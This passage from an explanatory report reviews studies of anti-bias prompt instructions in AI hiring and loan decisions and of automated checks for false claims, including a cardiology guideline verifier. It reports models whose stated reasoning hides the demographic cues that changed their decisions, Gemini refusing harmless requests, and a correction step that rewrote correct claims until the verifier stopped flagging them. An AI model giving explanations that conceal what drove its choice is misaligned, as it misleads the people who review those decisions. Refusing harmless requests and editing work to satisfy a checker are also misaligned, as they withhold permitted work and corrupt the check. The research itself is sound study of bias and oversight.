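- A legal reminder tells the model that discrimination by race, sex or age is unlawful.
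- An order to ignore demographic traits tells it to decide as if it had never seen them.
- A request to look for hidden assumptions asks it to check, for example, whether the job really needs a qualification that the candidate lacks.
- A fairness framework sets out principles at length, such as relying on job-related evidence and favouring no group in either direction.
- A name-stripping template removes the name, pronouns and photograph before the model reads the application.

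A name-stripping template does not rely on the model's obedience, but the other forms do.

### Early success on short scenarios

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or visa or make a job offer. Each scenario was about a paragraph long, and a yes always benefited the person described. The researchers then varied only the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 questions.

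Without any instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour over white men, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial gaps were smaller when a name signalled race than when the text stated it.

The researchers measured these gaps in log-odds because percentages can hide them. If a model approves 95% of one group, no other group's approval rate can be more than five points higher. On their scale, zero means no difference, and a score of 1.0 is equivalent to raising a 50% chance of approval to 73%.

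Telling the model that the law forbade considering protected characteristics worked especially well. So did telling it that the full profile was present only because of a technical quirk and asking it to imagine a version without those characteristics. Each wording brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

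Prompt changes unrelated to fairness also affected the gaps. Emotional phrasing enlarged them, and a formal bulleted list reduced them. The score varied about as much across all the rewrites as across the anti-bias instructions. Tamkin and colleagues also warned that people might give models longer documents, such as résumés, which could change the results.

### The same instructions in realistic hiring prompts

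In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked with real résumés and more detailed prompts. They took 120 information technology résumés, dropped nine very long ones, and made counterfactual pairs by changing names and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. The model had to decide whether to interview each candidate.

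The commercial models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open models were Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. Each setting was run with four anti-bias prompts:

1. A brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, which also asked the model to avoid political bias.
2. A warning from Tamkin and colleagues against discrimination in either direction, which mentioned legal consequences.
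3. An instruction to check for hidden assumptions and arbitrary requirements.
4. A framework of several paragraphs on equal opportunity, which warned that a hiring system might favour one group even with good intentions.

The researchers then added details that an employer might include. In some prompts, they gave the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In others, they wrote that more than 200 people had applied, and they told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

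The table shows how the racial gap changed, averaged over the four anti-bias prompts. In every row the model had an instruction not to discriminate.

| Added details | Form of answer | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| Meta's company description | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points in the three commercial models tested, 11 in Mistral |
| Meta's company description | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable in the commercial models |
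| Meta's description and the top-10% rule | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

The largest average gap in interview rates in any setting was 12 percentage points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. If 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants submitted the same résumés, a 12-point gap would give the Black applicants 120 more interviews.

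Meta's page included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the model to favour some groups. Karvonen and Marks removed these phrases, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Part of the increase may come from the harder decisions in the realistic prompts. With the simple prompts, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few decisions were close enough for a name to change them. Mistral accepted 87% in the simple setting but only 40% in the realistic one. If a name shifts the log-odds by a small fixed amount, the gap in percentage points is roughly proportional to:

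acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate)

This product is 0.11 at an acceptance rate of 87% and 0.24 at 40%, so the same underlying preference would produce a gap about twice as large at the lower rate. Mistral's gap grew more than fivefold, from 2 points to 11, so the lower acceptance rate probably explains only part of the increase.

The comparison also lacks a realistic prompt with no anti-bias instruction, so it can't show whether the instructions reduced the gap, only that a substantial gap remained.

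The test was still simpler than real hiring. It used résumés from one field and compared only two racial groups, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Tests on newer models and other tasks

Later work confirms the gaps but suggests they are often smaller. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4, on the same résumé collection. They found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, favouring women in five models and candidates with Black-sounding names in five. The models reasoned before answering, which may explain the smaller gaps. The statistical tests were deliberately strict and would have missed some weaker effects.

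*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models without any anti-bias instruction, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. The 13 later models either favoured Black candidates, by at most 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

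These gaps are smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found with anti-bias instructions in place. The résumés and prompts differed, so the comparison does not show that the instructions caused the larger gaps, but it does suggest that the rest of the prompt can matter more than the anti-bias line. If an employer's model has no measurable gap, the line may have nothing to correct.

The direction of bias can change with the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, whether to hire a candidate and how much to pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most offered women less pay. Adding a line about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt did not consistently reduce either gap. But the study scored bias by statistical significance,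 which depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap, so it may have missed partial improvements.

An instruction can also give the model a fair-minded role. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each model played either a recruiter without bias training or a senior expert with fairness training and a standardised method. In every combination of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions of the résumés. The senior role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

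Together, the hiring and salary results show a problem with instructions that name a disadvantaged group. Telling a model not to underrate women might improve its salary estimates but worsen its interview decisions. An instruction not to favour anyone avoids this conflict, but gaps remained when Karvonen and Marks included one in two of their prompts.

Instructions can also fail when the bias concerns writing style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told two models not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal English when grading students' work. Both still penalised these features, with effects ranging from medium to very large. The paper attributes this to associations deep in the models' weights, which is plausible, but the grades alone are not enough to identify the cause.

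Prompt instructions have worked better for recommendations. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested three models and found that telling them to be fair improved fairness by up to 74%, while the recommendations remained about as useful. However, the instruction sometimes led the models to promote particular groups too much.

Small changes in wording still affect recent models. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (*RupeeBias*, 2026) asked nine models for salary and pricing advice for Indian technology workers, changing only a detail such as caste, religion or home region. Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average. This figure counts differences in either direction, so it includes some erratic variation as well as consistent preferences.

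The researchers also worded each question in two or three ways and compared which groups received the higher figures. They compared the orderings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order each time and 0 means no relationship. For English prompts, the average of the lowest correlations was 0.53 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.31 for GPT-5.4 and 0.03 for DeepSeek V3.2. An anti-bias instruction that works with one version of a question may therefore need retesting when someone rewords the question.

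These experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The newer models may follow fairness instructions better, as GPT-5 did with the caution line, but this has to be tested with realistic prompts.

### Templates that strip names

Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude to imagine that a profile had been redacted. A prompt template can actually redact it by replacing the name with a candidate number and leaving out pronouns, photographs and dates of birth. This removes direct demographic signals, but the rest of the résumé may still reveal the candidate's demographics.

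Karvonen and Marks tested anti-bias instructions with anonymised résumés, adding one line that said the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown University and Emory University, in the same two cities, to signal a White one. When the prompt included Meta's company description, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges despite the instructions.

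A college can also suggest prestige or a particular kind of education, so race may not explain the whole gap. Editing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap, which is good evidence that race contributed to it.

Ordinary personal details can have the same effect. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups to make 4,000 versions signalling Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. The 18 models they tested tended to rank the Chinese and Caucasian versions highest, with Chinese men most often first, and the Indian and Malay versions lowest.

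Gemini 3 Flash could guess ethnicity almost as well from languages alone as from all the details together. The researchers scored its guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications. The model scored 0.97 with all the details and 0.13 with none of them. Its guesses about gender depended on several clues together, with activities such as a robotics club contributing the most.

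The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés may reveal less. A robotics club might also be relevant to a technical job. But when the versions differed only in the stated language, and the job did not require it, all four models tested still selected the Chinese-associated version most often.

The words candidates use to describe themselves can also affect salary estimates. Keita and colleagues separated the effect of names, titles and pronouns from the effect of words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The words typical of men raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and role in this part of the study. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap, so a template that removed them would have left the rest of the gap in place.

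A stricter template could pass on only the fields that the job requires, such as certificates, years of experience and specific skills. It would remove hobbies, most affiliations and any languages the job does not need. But it may also omit relevant experience that is too unusual to fit any field.

### Reasoning that does not mention the bias

An organisation might ask the model to explain each decision and then check the explanations for improper reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for references to race or gender and also had GPT-4o review them. They looked only at settings with a significant gap, yet found no explanation that gave either trait as a reason.

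They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning turned on, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the signalled race or gender reversed the decision for 63 résumés, but the reasoning contained no acknowledgement of this.

One résumé described a long career in military information technology. Claude judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but treated the same background as a weakness and rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

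Arcuschin and colleagues found the same pattern in loan decisions. Adding a sentence about an applicant's religion could change Claude Sonnet 4's decision, even when the model discussed only the finances in its reasoning. In one pair of applications with the same figures, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

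Some models mention demographic traits more openly than others. For one racial cue in the same study, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a trait doesn't prove that it influenced the decision. Grok's loan decisions often included a statement that the applicant's background was irrelevant. A search for demographic words would therefore flag some harmless reasoning and miss biased decisions that seem neutral.

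Asking for reasons does not reliably make decisions fairer either. In the Singapore study, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models comparing two résumés gave brief explanations, but the effect varied by model and had no significant overall direction. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiments, asking for reasons made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so an employer who does this may unknowingly change the hiring standard.

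### Editing the model's internal representation

As an alternative to instructions, Karvonen and Marks changed the calculations inside the model. As a language model reads, it converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts, including race and gender. The researchers' method makes the patterns for race and gender neutral:

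1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about people with different demographic traits, and record the activations.
2. Average the activations separately for the two groups, such as Black and White candidates.
3. Subtract one average from the other. After adjustment for how much each number normally varies, the result is a direction along which the model separates the groups.
4. Find the midpoint between the two group averages along this direction.
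5. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to that midpoint at every layer and for every piece of text.

Suppose that the activations for White candidates average 4 along the direction for race and those for Black candidates average −2. The midpoint is 1. If a résumé produces a value of 3.5, the program changes it to 1, and it does the same to a value of −1.8. Information in other directions, such as a candidate's programming experience, should remain mostly intact. In mathematical terms:

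new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

The program repeats this for gender. It makes the change while the model is running and requires no retraining.

The method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The researchers found the directions using short synthetic texts, but the edit still worked on real résumés. It also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was a college, which a name-stripping template would have left in.

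The side effects varied. The table shows scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
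| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The researchers attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this probably does not explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups have a 12-point gap, raising the lower group to the higher rate increases the average by only six points. Even if gender added another six, the total would be less than the observed rise of 13.5 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as more even-handed.

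The method also requires access to the model's activations. An organisation can apply it to an open model on its own computers, but a customer who uses GPT or Claude through an ordinary online service can't. Only the developer or another party with internal access could do so.

### Instructions that distort the output

A rule meant to correct bias can introduce false content if it applies where it should not. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and other historical figures. Google then stopped the tool from generating images of people.

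Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company post. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because users around the world might ask for something general, such as a person walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan added that the system had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

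Raghavan's post refers to tuning, so it does not show whether the fault came from a written instruction, training or both. A prompt rule such as "Show people of different backgrounds" can fail in the same way. It suits a request for a picture of doctors but can make a picture of a particular historical event inaccurate. A safer rule would apply only when neither the request nor the historical facts determine who should appear.

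The problems with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 came more directly from its prompt. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and said it would add checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers.

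In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. By testing different versions of the prompt, it traced the behaviour to lines instructing Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok's replies to extremist posts could therefore become extremist too.

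According to xAI, the update did not change the underlying model. A few lines of text overrode much of its usual behaviour, although instructions against discrimination often have only a limited effect. This may be because a model can readily adopt a tone when told to, but to ignore a name it has to suppress an influence that may not appear in its reasoning.

### Instructions for political even-handedness

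Political instructions usually ask the model to present the main positions fairly, use neutral terms and keep its own opinions to itself:

> On contested political questions, describe each major position in terms its supporters would accept. Apply the same standard of evidence to all sides. State well-established facts plainly.

The last sentence guards against false balance. People can reasonably disagree about how high a tax should be, but the current rate is a fact. A model told to always treat both sides equally could present a false figure as one opinion among several.

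In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The readers saw a left-leaning slant in most models, and a prompt asking for neutrality reduced the slant they saw. The study measured only perceived slant, and readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for bias or overlook a slant they share.

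Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* describes OpenAI's own test of 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly conservative through neutral to strongly liberal. OpenAI reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Answers to neutral questions were close to objective, while emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias. The most common faults were expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully and adopting the user's heated language.

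A 30% reduction does not show how much bias remains. The test also does not isolate the effect of an instruction, because the models it compares differ in training too.

In 2025, Anthropic measured political bias in Claude using pairs of requests. One request might ask for an essay defending a Republican policy and the other for one defending the Democratic alternative. A model judge then compared the quality and depth of the two answers. However, one argument may be stronger for reasons unrelated to the model.

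Many conservatives argue that the models lean left, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid what the order called "woke" AI. Democratic senator Edward Markey urged companies to resist, arguing that the government was using its power to impose political views. Axios reports that politicians on both sides have asked for proof that models are unbiased, but that it was unclear how companies could show they had complied with the order. OpenAI's researchers said that the public probably perceives more bias than their tests found.

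The developers' results depend on which questions they choose and what they count as neutral. "Estate tax" and "death tax," for example, refer to the same tax, but its American opponents prefer the second term. A developer that publishes its questions, scoring rules and system prompt at least lets critics repeat the test with different choices.

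## Automated review of finished text for false claims

Prompt instructions don't prevent all errors. An automated reviewer checks the finished text for those that remain and gives a verdict that people can compare with the truth.

Automated review has four main designs. Claim-level verification checks each statement against a reference source. Repeated sampling puts the same question to the writing model several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. A model judge reads the text and reports whether it contains errors. A trained detector has learned from examples labelled by people or other models.

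### Claim-level verification

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Split: a model breaks the text into single factual claims.
2. Retrieve: a search program finds passages that may bear on each claim.
3. Judge: a model compares the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open.
4. Revise: a model rewrites the claims that failed.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the first three steps into a score for long texts. They found that a single verdict per sentence was too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score for one answer is:

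score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's FActScore is its average score across all the prompts it answers. In the researchers' example, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10%, but a method that required every claim to be right would give both zero.

The formula assumes that each claim is either supported or not, that all claims are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but medical advice often does not, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication year. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can score higher by writing less.

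In 2023, human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies an average score of 58%. PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

A claim can be true even if a checker finds no support for it. For example, PerplexityAI's output included the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. A checker marked it unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page did not mention the job, although the newspaper's page did. Automated retrieval can also miss evidence that is on a different page.

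Min and colleagues also built an automated version that estimated a model's average score with an error below 2%. However, an average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. An organisation that wants to correct particular sentences needs accurate individual verdicts.

### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling needs no reference source. A model usually gives the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, but its answers tend to vary if it is guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, a protein variant, and sometimes names it as G12D.

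Their method collects about ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The method then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and Σ means the sum over all groups. A fuller version replaces the share with the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but the two versions performed about equally well.

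Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example with five answers about a bank's quarterly profit. Four say that it rose and one says that it did not:

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

The entropy would be zero if all five answers agreed and about 1.61 if all five differed. The organisation chooses a threshold and flags anything above it.

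Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They scored it with AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a simpler measure that treated different wordings as different answers.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

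The more serious weakness, as Hintsanen's test showed, is that a model may repeat the same wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address repeated errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors are. They asked four small open models each question three times and kept the questions for which no answer was right. A model said all three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. When asked who composed *The Mission*, a model gave three different wrong answers.

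At least two of the three wrong answers agreed for 59% to 77% of these questions with Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to 67% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16% to 30% with Dream 7B. An organisation therefore can't assume that a sampling check will work equally well on a different model.

Disagreement separated varying errors from right answers well, scoring 0.80 to 0.96, but it scored 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors, which is close to guessing. Part of this gap follows by definition, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they instead measured variation in the wording or meaning of the whole reply, the gap shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

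Checking the model's own probabilities also misses some errors. *HACK* found that between 9% and 43% of some types of hallucinations came with high certainty, even though the model knew the right answer. *DECK* (2026) points out that sampling and probability checks both miss errors that are consistent and confident. A different model may catch such an error, unless it shares the misconception.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even a model's internal calculations often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Darshan and colleagues offer some evidence for a less pessimistic view. In two models that build an answer by gradually filling in hidden words, signals from this process raised the score for detecting repeated errors to between 0.60 and 0.79, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on alone.

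### Model judges and trained detectors

A model judge can review a whole text in one call:

> Compare the answer with the document. List every statement in the answer that the document does not support.

This takes less computation than checking each claim separately. The judge can work without a document, but then it relies on what it learned in training.

A trained detector judges new text by patterns learned from its labelled examples, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained versions of a small Mistral model on different collections of errors. The detector's F1 was 0.996 on false answers that a model had written on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two collections of natural errors.

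Errors written on request apparently have recognisable features that natural errors lack. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in practice.

### Cardiology answers checked against guidelines

For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026), Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid had people audit the verifier's decisions. Many earlier evaluations treated every flagged claim as an error and every accepted claim as correct.

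The researchers wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. They instructed GPT-5.4 not to hedge, and it answered from memory in six or seven sentences. A real service would probably give the writing model the guideline, but leaving it out produced natural errors to study.

GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five guideline passages. It labelled each one supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the check ran again, for up to three rounds of correction. Unverifiable claims passed without changes.

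The researchers tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times, which gave 1,920 checked answers. The first pass produced 606 flags. The researchers examined all of them, and a practising internist confirmed the real errors.

| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
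| The claim was right according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Precision ranged from 45% to 51%, depending on the retrieval method, so counting every flag as an error would have roughly doubled the apparent number of errors.

The best results came from splitting the guidelines into individual recommendations and searching only the relevant section. Masimov and colleagues knew which section was relevant because they had written each question from it. A working service would have to identify the section first, and its precision would fall when it chose the wrong one.

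The 284 correct flags referred to 59 distinct errors, most of them subtle. Twenty-five were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six were citations to a part of a guideline that did not contain the cited information.

A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%, and only about 12% of the errors they caught were found by all three.

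These catch rates cover only the 59 errors that at least one run flagged, so they leave out any error that every run missed. Each run also appears to have started with a new answer from GPT-5.4. If so, some errors were absent from a run because GPT-5.4 had not made them that time. Checking one fixed answer three times might therefore raise the catch rate by less than it rose in the study.

### Why few accepted claims were wrong

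The internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included 11 claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

A miss rate of 3.2% is compatible with a catch rate of about 40% because the two have different denominators. The catch rate is a share of all wrong claims, while this miss rate is a share of all accepted claims, most of which are right.

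The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, and 3.2% of that total is about 452. Combining this estimate with the audited flags gives a rough picture of the first pass.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 284 | about 452 | about 736 |
| Other claims | 322 | about 13,822 | about 14,144 |
| Total | 606 | 14,274 | 14,880 |

On these figures, the verifier caught 284 of 736 wrong claims, or 39%. The miss rate among accepted claims is low mainly because GPT-5.4 made few errors. A verifier that accepted everything would have had a miss rate of 4.9%, so this one lowered it by less than two percentage points.

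The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on five errors, and the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 75%. The estimate's close match with the single-run figures is partly luck, since those figures leave out errors that no run flagged.

### Errors introduced by the correction step

After correction, 76 flagged claims remained in the final answers. Of these, 27 had been correct from the start and 49 were errors. The correction step introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

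Most of this damage began when the verifier flagged a correct claim as false. For example, an answer may give the right threshold for surgery, but the verifier compares it with a passage about a different group of patients and marks it false. The writing model, instructed to fix the claim, may then change the number or weaken the sentence until the verifier no longer flags it. Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, 15 became errors in this way.

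Correction still did more good than harm among the errors it addressed, fully repairing 38 of the 59 distinct errors and toning down another eight to make them more defensible. Highlighting the flagged claims without rewriting them would avoid the harm, but someone would have to check each flag, and about half the flags would be wrong.

Masimov and colleagues report a residual error rate of 1.7%, or 32 of 1,920 final answers. This rate counts only wrong claims that the verifier still flagged at the end and leaves out an estimated 452 that it accepted. If no answer contained more than one of those 452, they would affect about 24% of answers. The true share is probably lower, since some answers may contain several and later rewriting may have removed a few.

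The number of erroneous claims fell from 284 to 49, or 83%. The paper describes the reduction as roughly tenfold, from 284 to 32, but the first number counts claims and the second counts answers. Both comparisons count only flagged errors.

The five missed errors that the internist found were all slight changes to a limit, a patient group or a grade of recommendation. In two answers, for example, the threshold for a rapid heart rhythm was 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Such an error may be harmless for most patients but could change the decision for someone near the threshold.

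Each checked answer cost less than two cents, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using this kind of verifier.

### Results in other fields

Other studies have tested model judges on very different material:

- Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, used replies from mental-health chatbots. Of 4,418 replies, 87 contained a hallucination.
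- Lin and colleagues had two experts read 1,161 real reviews of machine-learning papers. People had written the reviews, and 20 of them contained a false claim about the paper.
- Chen and colleagues built a collection called TRIVIA+, in which models answer questions from supplied documents.
- Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The same 14 models had written the feedback.

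The table gives the results for each judge. The 29% for TRIVIA+ is calculated from the published precision, catch rate and accuracy, and the cardiology figures are the rough estimates above.

| Material and date of study | Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health replies, April 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0% |
| Peer reviews, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.3% |
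| Answers from documents, May 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | about 29% |
| Feedback on code, October 2025 | 14 models | usually below 25% | usually below 4% |
| Cardiology claims, November 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | about 39% | about 2% |

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is the best of these, with 17 of 20 false reviews caught and only three false alarms among 1,141 sound ones. But with only 20 false reviews in the test, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

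Newer models may do better on all of this material, but the judge model's age explains only part of the variation. On the mental-health replies, GPT-5 caught 15.4% of the hallucinations and o3 caught 7.6%.

### Evidence and agreement about what is wrong

A judge can check the claims in a peer review against the paper itself. For instance, one reviewer wrote that a system used the model Phi-3, but according to the paper, it used Phi-2. A judge who has the right passage needs little outside knowledge to find this error.

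The judges of mental-health replies saw only the user's message and the chatbot's reply. They had to recognise from memory that a drug or statistic was invented, and decide whether the advice was professionally appropriate. Sampling methods did little better. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, caught 17% of the hallucinations, and a related method called SAC3 caught none.

People found the task hard too. Hussain and colleagues scored 55 annotators against labels that either three people had agreed on or a senior expert had decided. The annotators' average F1 was 0.54, even after the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental-health providers averaged 0.43, patients 0.62 and members of the public 0.67.

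Some of the judges' apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as a hallucination. But such disagreements don't fully explain a catch rate of 9.3%, because anyone with an F1 of 0.54 must have caught at least 37% of the hallucinations, even with no false alarms.

Hussain and colleagues got better results by training a classifier on a model's answers to narrow questions, such as whether a reply named something implausible. The classifier caught 67% of the hallucinations and reached an F1 of 0.72, above the human average.

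That comparison makes the classifier look better than it would be in practice. Its published scores imply that about half of its test replies were bad and that it wrongly flagged nearly 20% of the good ones. If bad replies occurred at their natural rate of 2%, only about one flag in 15 would be right. A classifier that used only simple features such as length, punctuation and hedging words reached an F1 of 0.66, so much of what the better classifier detected may have been style.

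Lin and colleagues' detector, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on planted errors, had a similar weakness. It caught all 20 false reviews but also flagged 22.1% of the sound ones, so only 20 of its 272 flags were correct. It could still be useful as a first filter, because a human reader could skip more than three quarters of the reviews.

Detectors built for general text failed on peer reviews. In a test where half the reviews contained planted errors, four of these detectors scored 51% or 52%, about the same as guessing. They struggled to distinguish false statements from the many criticisms and opinions that reviews contain.

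### Length of the documents

Chen and colleagues grouped their results by the length of the source document. The table shows F1 scores for three kinds of reviewer, and the first two rows use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Reviewer | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Trained detector | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

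Five thousand characters is about two pages, and many contracts and medical records are far longer. In a longer document, the sentence that confirms or refutes a claim is a smaller part of what the reviewer has to read. F1 also depends on the base rate, which may differ between the three groups, so length might not explain the whole decline.

People also struggled with long documents. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators were individually right about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

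Errors are also harder to detect in longer texts. In Lin and colleagues' tests with planted errors, GPT-5.2 was 80% accurate on single sentences but 58% accurate on whole reviews. A single wrong detail is easy to overlook in an otherwise sound review. Splitting a text into claims helps if the retrieval step finds the right evidence for each one.

### Judges that approve too readily

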